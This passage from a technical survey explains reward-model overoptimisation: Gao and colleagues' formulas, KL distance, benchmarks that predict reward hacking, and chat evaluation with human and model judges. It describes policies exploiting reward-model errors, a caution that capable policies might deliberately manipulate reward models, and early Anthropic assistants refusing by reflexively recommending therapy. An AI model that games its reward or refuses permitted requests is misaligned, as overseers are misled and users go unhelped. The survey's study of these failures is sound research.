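The resulting plot shows the proxy and gold rewards against KL distance. Gao and colleagues shifted all scores so that the initial policy averages zero, and rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. The proxy curve rises throughout, while the gold curve rises more slowly, peaks and then falls. The gap between the curves shows how much of the apparent progress is false.

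### The formulas

Gao and colleagues found that the gold curves have a simple shape if one plots them against d, the square root of the KL distance. For reinforcement learning with PPO, the gold reward is approximately

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

and for best-of-n sampling it is approximately

R(d) = d (α − β d)

In both, α describes how fast the gold reward rises with d, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which papers also call β. The logarithm is natural, and each method has its own fitted values of α and β.

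Best-of-n sampling helps explain why the square root appears. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve and the judge makes no errors, the best of n responses lies on average about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. The KL distance of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is close to log n − 1 for large n. The gain in quality therefore grows roughly with the square root of the KL distance, until the judge's errors begin to matter.

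With α = 1 and β = 0.3, values chosen only for illustration, the PPO curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β log d, is zero. This happens at log d = (α − β)/β = 2.33, which gives a d of about 10.3 and a KL distance of about 106. The gold reward there is β times d, or about 3.1. By a KL distance of about 786, the gold reward has fallen back to zero, and the policy is no better than the model it started from.

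The curve is also fairly flat around its peak. In this example, the gold reward stays within about a sixth of its maximum between KL distances of 25 and 225. A researcher who checks quality at a few points with a noisy judge could easily see a plateau and miss that the policy has passed its peak. Small improvements in the reward model matter a lot. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak to a KL distance of about 400 and raises the maximum gold reward from 3.1 to 5.0.

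With the same two values, the best-of-n formula peaks at a gold reward of 0.83, where d = α/(2β), or about 1.7. This corresponds to choosing among 43 responses. The two peaks do not show which method is better, because in practice the methods have different coefficients.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas after trying several, so a good fit to the same data is only modest evidence for them. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger. They settled on it using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL distance of about 6), then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000 (a KL distance of about 10), and the formula predicted the results well. The PPO formula cannot be right near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

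*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the PPO formula to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The formula fitted GPT-4 win rates, used in place of the gold reward, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL distance. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse. Overoptimisation therefore does not require an explicit reward model, although this evidence relies on GPT-4's judgements, which have their own biases.

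### What moves the peak

Larger reward models postpone the decline. In the PPO experiments, Gao and colleagues could fit the results for reward models of every size with the same α, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Small and large reward models therefore produce much the same early progress and differ only later in training, which is a good reason not to judge a reward model by a short run.

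Gao and colleagues saw no sign that a larger, more capable policy exploits the reward model's errors sooner, though they compared only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same.

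They offer an explanation of why the gold reward turns down at all, which starts from a simple case. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both following bell curves with a mean of zero. Among responses with a proxy reward of p, the average gold reward is then

p × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, half of every gain in proxy reward is real. With this kind of noise, the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls. A fall requires a second kind of error, in which the relation between proxy and gold reward changes as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, a reward model may learn to reward length even after it stops helping. They attribute most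 of β to this second kind of error, which is a plausible reading of the coefficients, but the experiments did not test it separately.

### KL distance as a ruler

KL distance works well for tracking one method on one task, but poorly for comparing methods. PPO needed a far larger KL distance than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, and also to overoptimise. Best-of-n sampling only picks among responses the initial policy already writes, so its KL distance grows with the logarithm of n. PPO updates the policy repeatedly, each time starting from the last version, and without a KL penalty its KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

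Gao and colleagues also point out that some changes to a policy have no effect on either reward. A policy could start using particular synonyms more often, which would raise its KL distance without changing quality. A small, well-targeted change could also alter its behaviour drastically while adding little KL distance. In the comments on the forum post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, someone who appears to be one of the researchers says the team used KL mostly because earlier work had.

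The task also matters, because the KL distance of a response adds up over its tokens. Huang and colleagues' policies wrote at most 53 tokens, so a KL distance of 50 is a large change of about one unit per token. Over a 500-token chat response, the same total would be a mild change. Their runs failed at distances of 50 and 85, well below the peak at 106 in the example above, so there is no general KL distance at which training should stop.

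Plotting the gold reward against the proxy reward instead makes PPO and best-of-n sampling look much more alike. PPO starts with a larger gap between the two rewards, but its gold reward peaks higher.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty did no more to prevent overoptimisation than stopping early would. At a given KL distance, runs with different penalties had the same gold reward, but the penalty raised the proxy reward and so widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in their other PPO runs, but they warn that this result may depend on their settings, so it is not a reason to drop the penalty in general. If the result does hold elsewhere, Stiennon and colleagues' sweep over penalties was in effect a sweep over stopping points, and the stopping point is the useful thing to tune, using an independent measure of quality.

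### Limits of a synthetic gold model

A gold reward model is right by definition, so the method leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. For example, a policy that perfectly satisfied the 2019 labellers who favoured copied sentences would still have been a copier, and a gold model trained on their choices would have given it a high score.

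The gold and proxy models may also be too similar, since all of them were GPT-3 models and probably shared some blind spots. A response that exploits a shared blind spot scores well with both, so it appears as progress on the plot. Real quality could therefore start to fall before the gold score does. The gold model's scores also become doubtful at large KL distances, because it was trained on comparisons of ordinary responses and is no better equipped than the proxy to score very strange ones. The synthetic labels also lacked the noise in human labels.

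Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that the formulas may fail for policies that can. They wrote this in 2022 about GPT-3, and policies have become far more capable since.

Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with human labellers, so none of this casts doubt on the basic pattern. The exact coefficients, however, are much less certain to carry over to people.

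### The value of more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data makes a reward model harder to exploit, but they could not find a clean formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxy reward models were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

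Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a formula for the missing part. They treat optimisation as picking the best from a set of responses whose gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, given only the results of M comparisons. In this model, the improvement in gold reward cannot exceed

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

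where K is the KL distance that the policy may use and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A policy gains nothing from moving further if the comparisons do not contain the information to tell it where to go, and it gains nothing from extra comparisons if it has to stay close to the reference model.

To test the part about data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward across all n. For the smallest proxy, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M.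 The first two are so close that the exact form is uncertain at that size. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit slightly better than log M.

Either form implies that returns diminish quickly. Doubling the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 raises √(log M) by less than 3%. Stiennon and colleagues saw something similar with human labels. Doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

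The set-up improves on the 2022 one in some respects. The gold and proxy models come from different families, so they are less likely to share errors. The researchers also repeated some of the experiments with noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold model, and still found the slow growth, with a slightly looser fit. But Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies, and they leave that and human preferences to future work. Their theory suggests letting the KL distance grow with log(pM), and log M is only 12.6 for 300,000 comparisons. PPO normally goes far beyond such distances and uses KL much less efficiently than best-of-n sampling, so the figure should not serve as a stopping rule for PPO.

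### Reward-model benchmarks as predictors

Choosing a reward model by its score on a benchmark would take much less compute than training a policy with every candidate. Each benchmark item contains a prompt, a good response and one or more bad ones, and the score is how often the reward model rates the good response highest. Whether this score predicts the quality of the trained policy depends on how hard one optimises the policy against the reward model.

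*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) pairs one good response with three bad ones for most prompts, so random guessing scores 25%. It covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth part has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the reward model's scores differ less among correct answers than between correct and wrong ones. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. By contrast, many earlier benchmarks took their prompts from the tests researchers later use to evaluate the policy, which can make the correlation between benchmark and policy scores look stronger than it is.

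Malik and colleagues first tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling. A policy with eight billion parameters wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven common tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following, and each reward model picked one. The reward models' average results on these tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores. The benchmark's factuality questions were the best single predictor, and its mathematics questions predicted results in both mathematics and coding.

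The correlation was much weaker for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, the supervised version of an open model called Tülu 3, with 17 different reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The policy scored 54.1 before this training. Poor reward models produced poor policies, so the benchmark did identify the worst reward models. But all the decent ones, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 scored by a Tülu 3 model trained directly on the same preference data.

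The difference in optimisation pressure may explain much of this contrast. Best-of-16 sampling has a KL distance of only 1.8, so the reward model scores responses that the initial policy would plausibly have written, like those in a benchmark. PPO changes the policy until it writes responses unlike those in any fixed set. Malik and colleagues also report the best intermediate checkpoint from each reward model's runs, across several settings. This is sensible for finding a good policy, but it hides how badly a run overoptimises afterwards. Two reward models with the same reported result might behave very differently if training continued.

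Some of the highest-scoring reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's assistant model. But when Malik and colleagues used a reward model built on Llama Instruct to train the Tülu 3 policy, performance dropped sharply, and a lower KL penalty did not fix it. Tülu 3 started from the same pretrained Llama model as Llama Instruct but had different post-training. Reward models trained on a different set of prompts than PPO used also did worse, though the starting model mattered most. The researchers conclude that the reward model and policy should share a lineage. They advise others to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

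Classic pipelines meet this condition automatically, because the reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model. The condition fails when someone uses a ready-made reward model from a leaderboard. It is unclear why a reward model so closely related to the policy should train it badly. A reward model built on Llama Instruct may score the Tülu policy's responses inaccurately because they are too unlike the text it was trained on. The experiment covers only one policy and only reward models that use the policy's tokenizer, so it is too early to say how general the effect is.

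Other work also suggests that accuracy is only part of what makes a reward model useful. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than highly accurate ones on question-answering tasks. Malik and colleagues cite a possible reason from a 2025 study by Razin and colleagues, who found that the spread of a reward model's scores also matters. An accurate reward model that gives all of a policy's responses nearly the same score gives PPO little to learn from. Frick, Li and colleagues addressed the same concern in 2024 with Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark whose results they related to actual RLHF training. One part measures agreement with human preferences, and the other measures whether a reward model favours correct answers.

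### Benchmarks designed to predict overoptimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked which benchmark designs predict overoptimisation. They worked with mathematics problems, where the correctness of the final answer can stand in for the true reward and nobody has to agree on a matter of taste. For each of 14 published reward models, they ran best-of-n sampling with n up to 1,024 and fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to both the true and the proxy reward. They then computed

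γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true-reward curve)

A γ of zero means the reward model tracks the true reward perfectly. If the true gain were always half the proxy gain, γ would be 1. Reward models with a low γ produced better policies, and γ explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results. But measuring γ takes over 500,000 responses per reward model, which is far too many for routine use.

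Kim and colleagues therefore compared 16 benchmark designs that take less compute to see which predict γ. The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that the benchmark score explains, for five of these designs and the two policies in the study.

| Correct responses | Incorrect responses | r², MetaMath-Mistral 7B | r², Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human solution | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
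| Three styles of a GPT-4o solution | Three styles of a GPT-4o solution | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| One human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The design in the top row, used for the mathematics questions in the original RewardBench, predicts almost nothing. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and skipped steps, while GPT-4 wrote out every step, so a reward model could tell the two apart without checking any mathematics. Rewriting the human solutions in a model's style removes most of this difference. Taking incorrect responses from many models also helps, probably because training exposes a reward model to many kinds of error. The second row, the design of a benchmark called RM-Bench, indicates that three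 stylistic versions of one response are a poor substitute for responses from many models.

How well a reward model's score predicted results also depended on the scoring rule. Under a strict rule, the model gets credit only if it ranks every correct response above every incorrect one. Under a lenient rule, it gets credit for each pair it orders correctly. Strict scores better predicted γ and best-of-n results, while lenient scores better predicted PPO results. This makes sense because best-of-n sampling uses only the top response, whereas PPO learns from the scores of all the responses the policy writes.

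Kim and colleagues interpret their own results as an example of Goodhart's law. One of the benchmark designs that predicted γ best, with an r² close to 0.9, explained only 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another design explained over 83%. They advise against designing a benchmark purely to predict γ. The advice is sound, but with 14 reward models the difference between 74% and 83% could be chance. The correlations are also strong partly because the benchmark, γ and one of the final tests all use the same 500 mathematics problems. Results on a separate set of problems from the Chinese college entrance exam ease this concern somewhat.

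There is less evidence outside mathematics. Kim and colleagues tested their design on coding and safety with nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. It predicted coding results better than the two existing benchmarks. On safety, it ranked the reward models in roughly the right order, but its r² was not significant. RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation with safety results, so a researcher who relied on it would have tended to pick the worse reward models.

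A benchmark is therefore useful for discarding bad reward models and for choosing one for best-of-n sampling, but it cannot replace measuring the policy itself when training with PPO.

### Reward models that go out of date

A benchmark score describes a reward model at one moment, but the policy whose responses the reward model scores keeps changing. A reward model trained on the SFT model's responses may be accurate at the start of PPO and unreliable by the end, even though it hasn't changed. The obvious remedy is to periodically collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model.

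Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to estimate what this is worth. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the rewards of the rounds add up to

R(d) = d (α − β log d + β log k)

The gain over a single round is β d log k. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.3, splitting the distance to the peak into four rounds would raise the gold reward from 3.1 to about 7.4. This is surely too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances of the rounds add up, and the formula breaks down for very short rounds. Still, it suggests that fresh comparisons help most when the policy moves far from its starting point. This is consistent with Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, in which collecting labels throughout training helped on summarisation but not on the simple style tasks.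 Retraining does not reduce the part of the error that α already includes, such as noise in the scores.

New human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for other ways to keep a reward model current. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, a 2026 paper that uses the TL;DR task, gives the reward model the policy's changing internal states so that its scores can account for shifts in the policy. A higher win rate at the end of training would be encouraging for any such method, but it would not show whether the method prevents the decline in quality or only delays it past the last checkpoint. Testing this requires training past the usual stopping point and plotting quality against KL distance, using a judge that had no part in the reward.

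## Chat and instruction-following tasks and how they are scored

Most chat requests have no single right answer. When OpenAI sorted customers' prompts to its early instruction-following models, about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming and about 18% for classification or question answering. Chat tasks need a judge because a program can't grade a short story the way it checks a multiple-choice answer. Word overlap with a reference is even less useful here than for summaries, since two good stories may share few words.

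Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, give an example of a difference between two models that a fixed check, in this case a multiple-choice question, does not detect. They asked both models what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and both correctly answered that the money supply increases. They then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a pretrained model, wrote "increasing the money supply" in all three. Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on conversations, explained the effects on interest rates, prices and jobs.

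### Conversations with crowdworkers

Anthropic used live conversations both to train its early assistants and to measure them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers asked a 52-billion-parameter model for help with anything they liked. At each turn, the worker saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from it. In separate conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two. The conversations produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

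To compare two models, crowdworkers chatted with both at once. The researchers turned the resulting win rates into Elo ratings, a system that originally ranked chess players:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Here Δ is A's rating minus B's. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 200 points to 76%. Reward models use the same pairwise formula in different units, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. Researchers can therefore put the reward model's predictions and people's choices on the same scale.

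Bai and colleagues did this for snapshots of the policy from various points in training. The Elo ratings rose considerably but did not match the reward model's predictions. The researchers attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the policy's responses moving away from those in the reward model's training data.

For much of training, the reward model's score rose nearly linearly with the square root of the KL distance. The proposed explanation is that, for small changes to the policy, the KL distance grows with the square of the change, while the reward grows in proportion to the change because the initial policy has not yet been optimised for reward. The reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the KL distance. This relationship describes only the proxy reward, and the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments eventually fell.

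Collecting crowdworkers' ratings throughout training is slow, so Bai and colleagues also tried a faster check. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained the policy with one and scored it with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. The gap probably understates the problem, since both reward models may make the same errors.

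The crowdworkers' judgements were also fairly noisy. Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant, and selected them by how well they wrote instead of how often they agreed with researchers. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, compared with 77% for Stiennon and colleagues' closely supervised labellers. Workers often preferred responses with broken web links, which suggests that they rarely checked facts.

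Elo ratings are also hard to compare between experiments. Anthropic's ratings for its prompted models were closer together than in its earlier study, and the researchers suggest this may be because the sampling, the pool of workers or the workers' expectations had changed.

A single combined rating for helpfulness and harmlessness would have hidden a serious fault. Early in Anthropic's project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They scored higher on harmful requests than nearly all the training comparisons, while their helpfulness scores could still improve. Refusing is easy to learn and scores well on harmlessness. The reward model's training data also contained few good alternatives to refusing, because workers had steered conversations about harmful requests towards the worse response. Anthropic partly fixed this by training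 on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and reported the two qualities separately.

### Customers' prompts and hired labellers

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) evaluated OpenAI's InstructGPT on prompts that customers had typed into a web interface for the company's models, with at most 200 from each user. They split the prompts by user so that nobody contributed to both training and testing. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, ranked responses for the reward model and did the main evaluation.

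In the main evaluation, labellers compared each policy's response with that of a 175-billion-parameter supervised model. Ouyang and colleagues chose this model because it performed near the middle of the group. This is sensible, because win rates close to 0% or 100% make it hard to see differences between policies. On this test, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did better than the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

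At the larger size, labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a prefix that put it in an instruction-following mode. InstructGPT had not changed, so the 14-point drop came entirely from GPT-3's better responses. Two researchers each spent an hour writing candidate prefixes, and the one that earned GPT-3 the highest reward model score was used.

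The policy might have learned only the tastes of the people who trained it, as in the 2019 experiments, so Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group did. Its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the first group. But both groups came from the same contracting companies, and neither had written the prompts, so both had to guess what the customers wanted.

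The instructions to labellers also changed, from prioritising helpfulness during training to prioritising truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. This makes the result somewhat more convincing, because the judges applied a stricter standard than the one used for the reward. Labellers also answered specific questions about each response. For instance, on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, they found that InstructGPT made things up in 21% of responses and GPT-3 in 41%.

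Other common measures would have been misleading on these prompts. During supervised fine-tuning, held-out loss was lowest after one pass through the data, but reward-model scores and human preferences kept improving with further passes, so the researchers trained for 16. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, although RLHF lowered scores on some public datasets.

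### Simulated annotators

Human judges must be paid to evaluate each new version of a policy. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $242 to compare one model's responses on 805 prompts. They also built a simulator that replaces the annotators with language models, both to label training data and to evaluate policies. Evaluation with the simulator costs about a twenty-fifth as much.

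The simulator has 13 annotators, each a commercial language model with a particular prompt. The prompts differ in format, in their worked examples and in how many comparisons the model judges at once. For training data, the simulator flips 25% of the labels at random. It doesn't flip labels for evaluation, since random errors would not change the ranking of the models. Without the flips, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of comparisons, nearly as often as a fourth person did (66%).

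Agreement on single comparisons does not guarantee that the simulator ranks training methods correctly, so Dubois, Li and colleagues also tested the rankings. They trained LLaMA-7B with several methods on simulated labels and evaluated the results with simulated annotators, then did the same with human labels and human judges. The table shows how often each model beat Davinci003, an OpenAI model from 2022.

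| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 sampling | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-n responses) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the SFT models. The paper's headline rank correlation is 0.98, where 1 means identical order, but that includes models such as GPT-4 and untuned LLaMA, which the researchers did not train and which almost any judge could rank correctly. Without them the correlation is 0.94, which is still good, though it is based on only six methods and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The simulator could not have confidently separated PPO from best-of-n sampling, while the human judges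 put them more than four points apart.

The random flips affected overoptimisation. With human labels, the win rate first rose with the proxy reward and then fell, and the noisy simulator reproduced this. When a single GPT-4 prompt provided all the labels, the win rate did not fall in the range tested, and best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO, which contradicts the human results. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as the 13 annotators did, but its labels were more consistent. A single GPT-4 label contradicted the majority of three others 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the noisy simulator.

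Dubois, Li and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which the policy can exploit sooner. This is plausible, but noise can't be the only cause of overoptimisation, because Gao and colleagues found it with noise-free labels. The GPT-4 curve might also have started to fall with further training.

One result shows that using the same simulator for labels and evaluation can overstate progress. PPO on simulated labels improved the SFT model's win rate by about ten points when the simulated annotators were the judges. But when people judged the best policy from this training, it won 43% of comparisons, and the SFT model won 44%. With human judges, PPO on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt reached 50%, and PPO on human labels reached 55%. The noisy simulator is useful for choosing between methods, which researchers should then retrain on better labels. Its win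 rates are weak evidence of whether people will like a policy trained on its labels.

### Fixed prompt sets with a model judge

The evaluation part of AlpacaFarm became a separate benchmark, AlpacaEval. Like several other benchmarks, it uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as judge. The designers of these benchmarks mostly check them against Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, call the Arena a "silver standard" because it is the largest public source of human votes but its visitors may attend to surface features more than to accuracy.

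| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard, first version | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80 two-turn questions written by researchers | 805 instructions from five public test sets | 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena | Difficult requests from real users |
| Scoring | Grade out of 10 for each turn, with no comparison response | Probability that the judge prefers the response to GPT-4 Turbo's | Five-point preference against a response by GPT-4 (March 2023) | Score from −100 to 100, with a penalty for length |
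| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro | A language model that reasons before scoring |
| Reported agreement with people | 85% of individual comparisons, ties excluded | Rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, after adjusting for length | Rank correlation of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena | "Very strong" correlation |

Zheng and colleagues wrote ten MT-Bench questions in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has two turns, and the second builds on the first. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The final score is the average grade over all 160 turns.

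AlpacaEval has 805 prompts from five sources, including 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Most are everyday requests, such as asking for help with handwriting or for the causes of the Great Depression. Researchers combined the sources to resemble real use of a public demo. On 200 real prompts from that demo, models' win rates were very close to those on the 805.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard automatically from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. They removed duplicates, longer conversations and non-English text, then grouped the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as being specific and requiring problem-solving, and they dropped prompts with fewer than six. The final set has 500 prompts, two from each of 250 topics. For each prompt, the judge writes its own answer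 before comparing the two responses, and it sees them in both orders, which gives 1,000 judgements per model.

*WildBench* (2024) also uses real users' requests and tested 40 models. Its judge must reason through the comparison before giving a score, which makes the result easier to interpret.

The agreement figures in the table measure different things. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with them on 85% of comparisons, and they agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% when the two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better.

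Researchers who use these tasks to follow training usually compare closely matched models, such as two checkpoints from the same run. Suppose people prefer the later checkpoint 60% of the time and the judge disagrees with them at random on 30% of prompts. The judge will prefer the later checkpoint only 54% of the time. On 500 prompts, 54% is within two standard errors of 50%, the rate expected if there were no improvement.

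Rank correlations with Chatbot Arena have a similar weakness. A benchmark can fairly easily get a high correlation across dozens of models that range from very weak to very strong, even if it cannot order two similar policies. Li and colleagues therefore also measured the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Among 20 strong models in April 2024, this share was 87% for Arena-Hard, 83% for AlpacaEval and 23% for MT-Bench.

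These figures also depend on who computes them. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 for AlpacaEval, while Li and colleagues find 0.92. The abstract of the Arena-Hard paper gives 98.6% for Arena-Hard, but its main comparison gives 93.2%. That comparison also includes a stricter measure, which credits a benchmark only for pairs of models that both it and Chatbot Arena confidently rank the same way. On this measure, Arena-Hard scored 91% and AlpacaEval 83%. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) repeated the measurement with ten models and reported 76% for Arena-Hard, 64% for AlpacaEval and 84% for its own benchmark. Each of these benchmarks comes out ahead in the paper that introduced or revised it, so small differences between them are weak evidence that one is better.

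### Changing the comparison model or the judge

The same policy can have very different win rates in different evaluation setups. Alpaca 7B, an early fine-tuned version of LLaMA, won 39.2% of comparisons with Davinci003 on the 805 AlpacaFarm prompts. It won 2.6% on the same prompts in AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo wrote the comparison responses. The judge also changed, but most of the drop surely comes from the different comparison responses.

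A strong comparison model can also make real progress hard to see. Suppose training raises a policy's win rate from 40% to 50% against one comparison model, and a stronger model beats that comparison model 90% of the time. Under the pairwise formula, the policy's win rate against the stronger model would rise from 6.9% to 10%. With 805 prompts, and treating the two measurements as independent, the first gain is about four standard errors and the second about two. The best comparison model for following a training run is therefore about as strong as the policy, such as the SFT model. However, other researchers can't compare their results with win rates measured this way.

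Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues changed only the judge, keeping GPT-4 Turbo's responses as the comparison. The table shows four models' length-controlled win rates under each judge, which estimate what the win rates would be if both responses were the same length.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
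| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges rank the four models in the same order, but Mistral Large's win rate ranges from 28% to 46% depending on the judge, partly because it did best when judging itself. Its lead over the older GPT-4 is 2.5 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, which could be chance, and 11 points with itself as judge. Two RLHF methods are often closer in quality than these models, so changing the judge could well reverse their order, as happened with PPO and ReMax on Reddit summaries.

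Grades given without a comparison response also depend on the judge model. Zheng and colleagues warn that these grades probably shift more than pairwise results do when the judge changes. MT-Bench scores from a new judge therefore can't be added to a learning curve built with a different one.

### What the scores show during training

Early in training, chat scores mostly measure whether a model answers in the expected way. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on different amounts of conversation data and also tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

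| Training data | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | 35.2% |
| 4.8 million tokens (about 3,000 conversations) | 5.95 | 37.3% |
| 184 million tokens | 6.04 | 44.1% |
| 370 million tokens | 6.00 | 47.1% |

The first 3,000 conversations produced nearly all of the gain on MT-Bench, while MMLU kept improving with more data. These results come from supervised fine-tuning, but a policy trained with RLHF may also plateau quickly by adopting a style the judge scores highly. MT-Bench scores can therefore level off while a model is still learning, or rise steeply without the model gaining knowledge.

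PPO can further improve a model's style after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In AlpacaFarm, the SFT model answered a question about the five most common causes of stress by listing them in one sentence. After PPO, the model gave a numbered list and explained each one. Many users would find the second answer more helpful, but it's also much longer, and both human and simulated annotators favoured longer responses.

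Average scores can hide weak results on difficult requests. In MT-Bench comparisons against several other models, Vicuna-13B won 40% of the time in writing but 18% in mathematics, while GPT-3.5 won 51% in writing and 64% in mathematics. Because each category has only ten questions, a real improvement in mathematics would barely change the average.

The judge may also fail on these requests. On ten mathematics questions, each shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. In one example, it could solve the problem by itself but was misled by the answers it was shown. Asking the judge to work through the problem first reduced the failures to six, and giving it a reference answer it had written separately reduced them to three. This was a small test of a 2023 model. Current judges are much better at mathematics, but the same problem remains for any request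 that is too hard for the judge.

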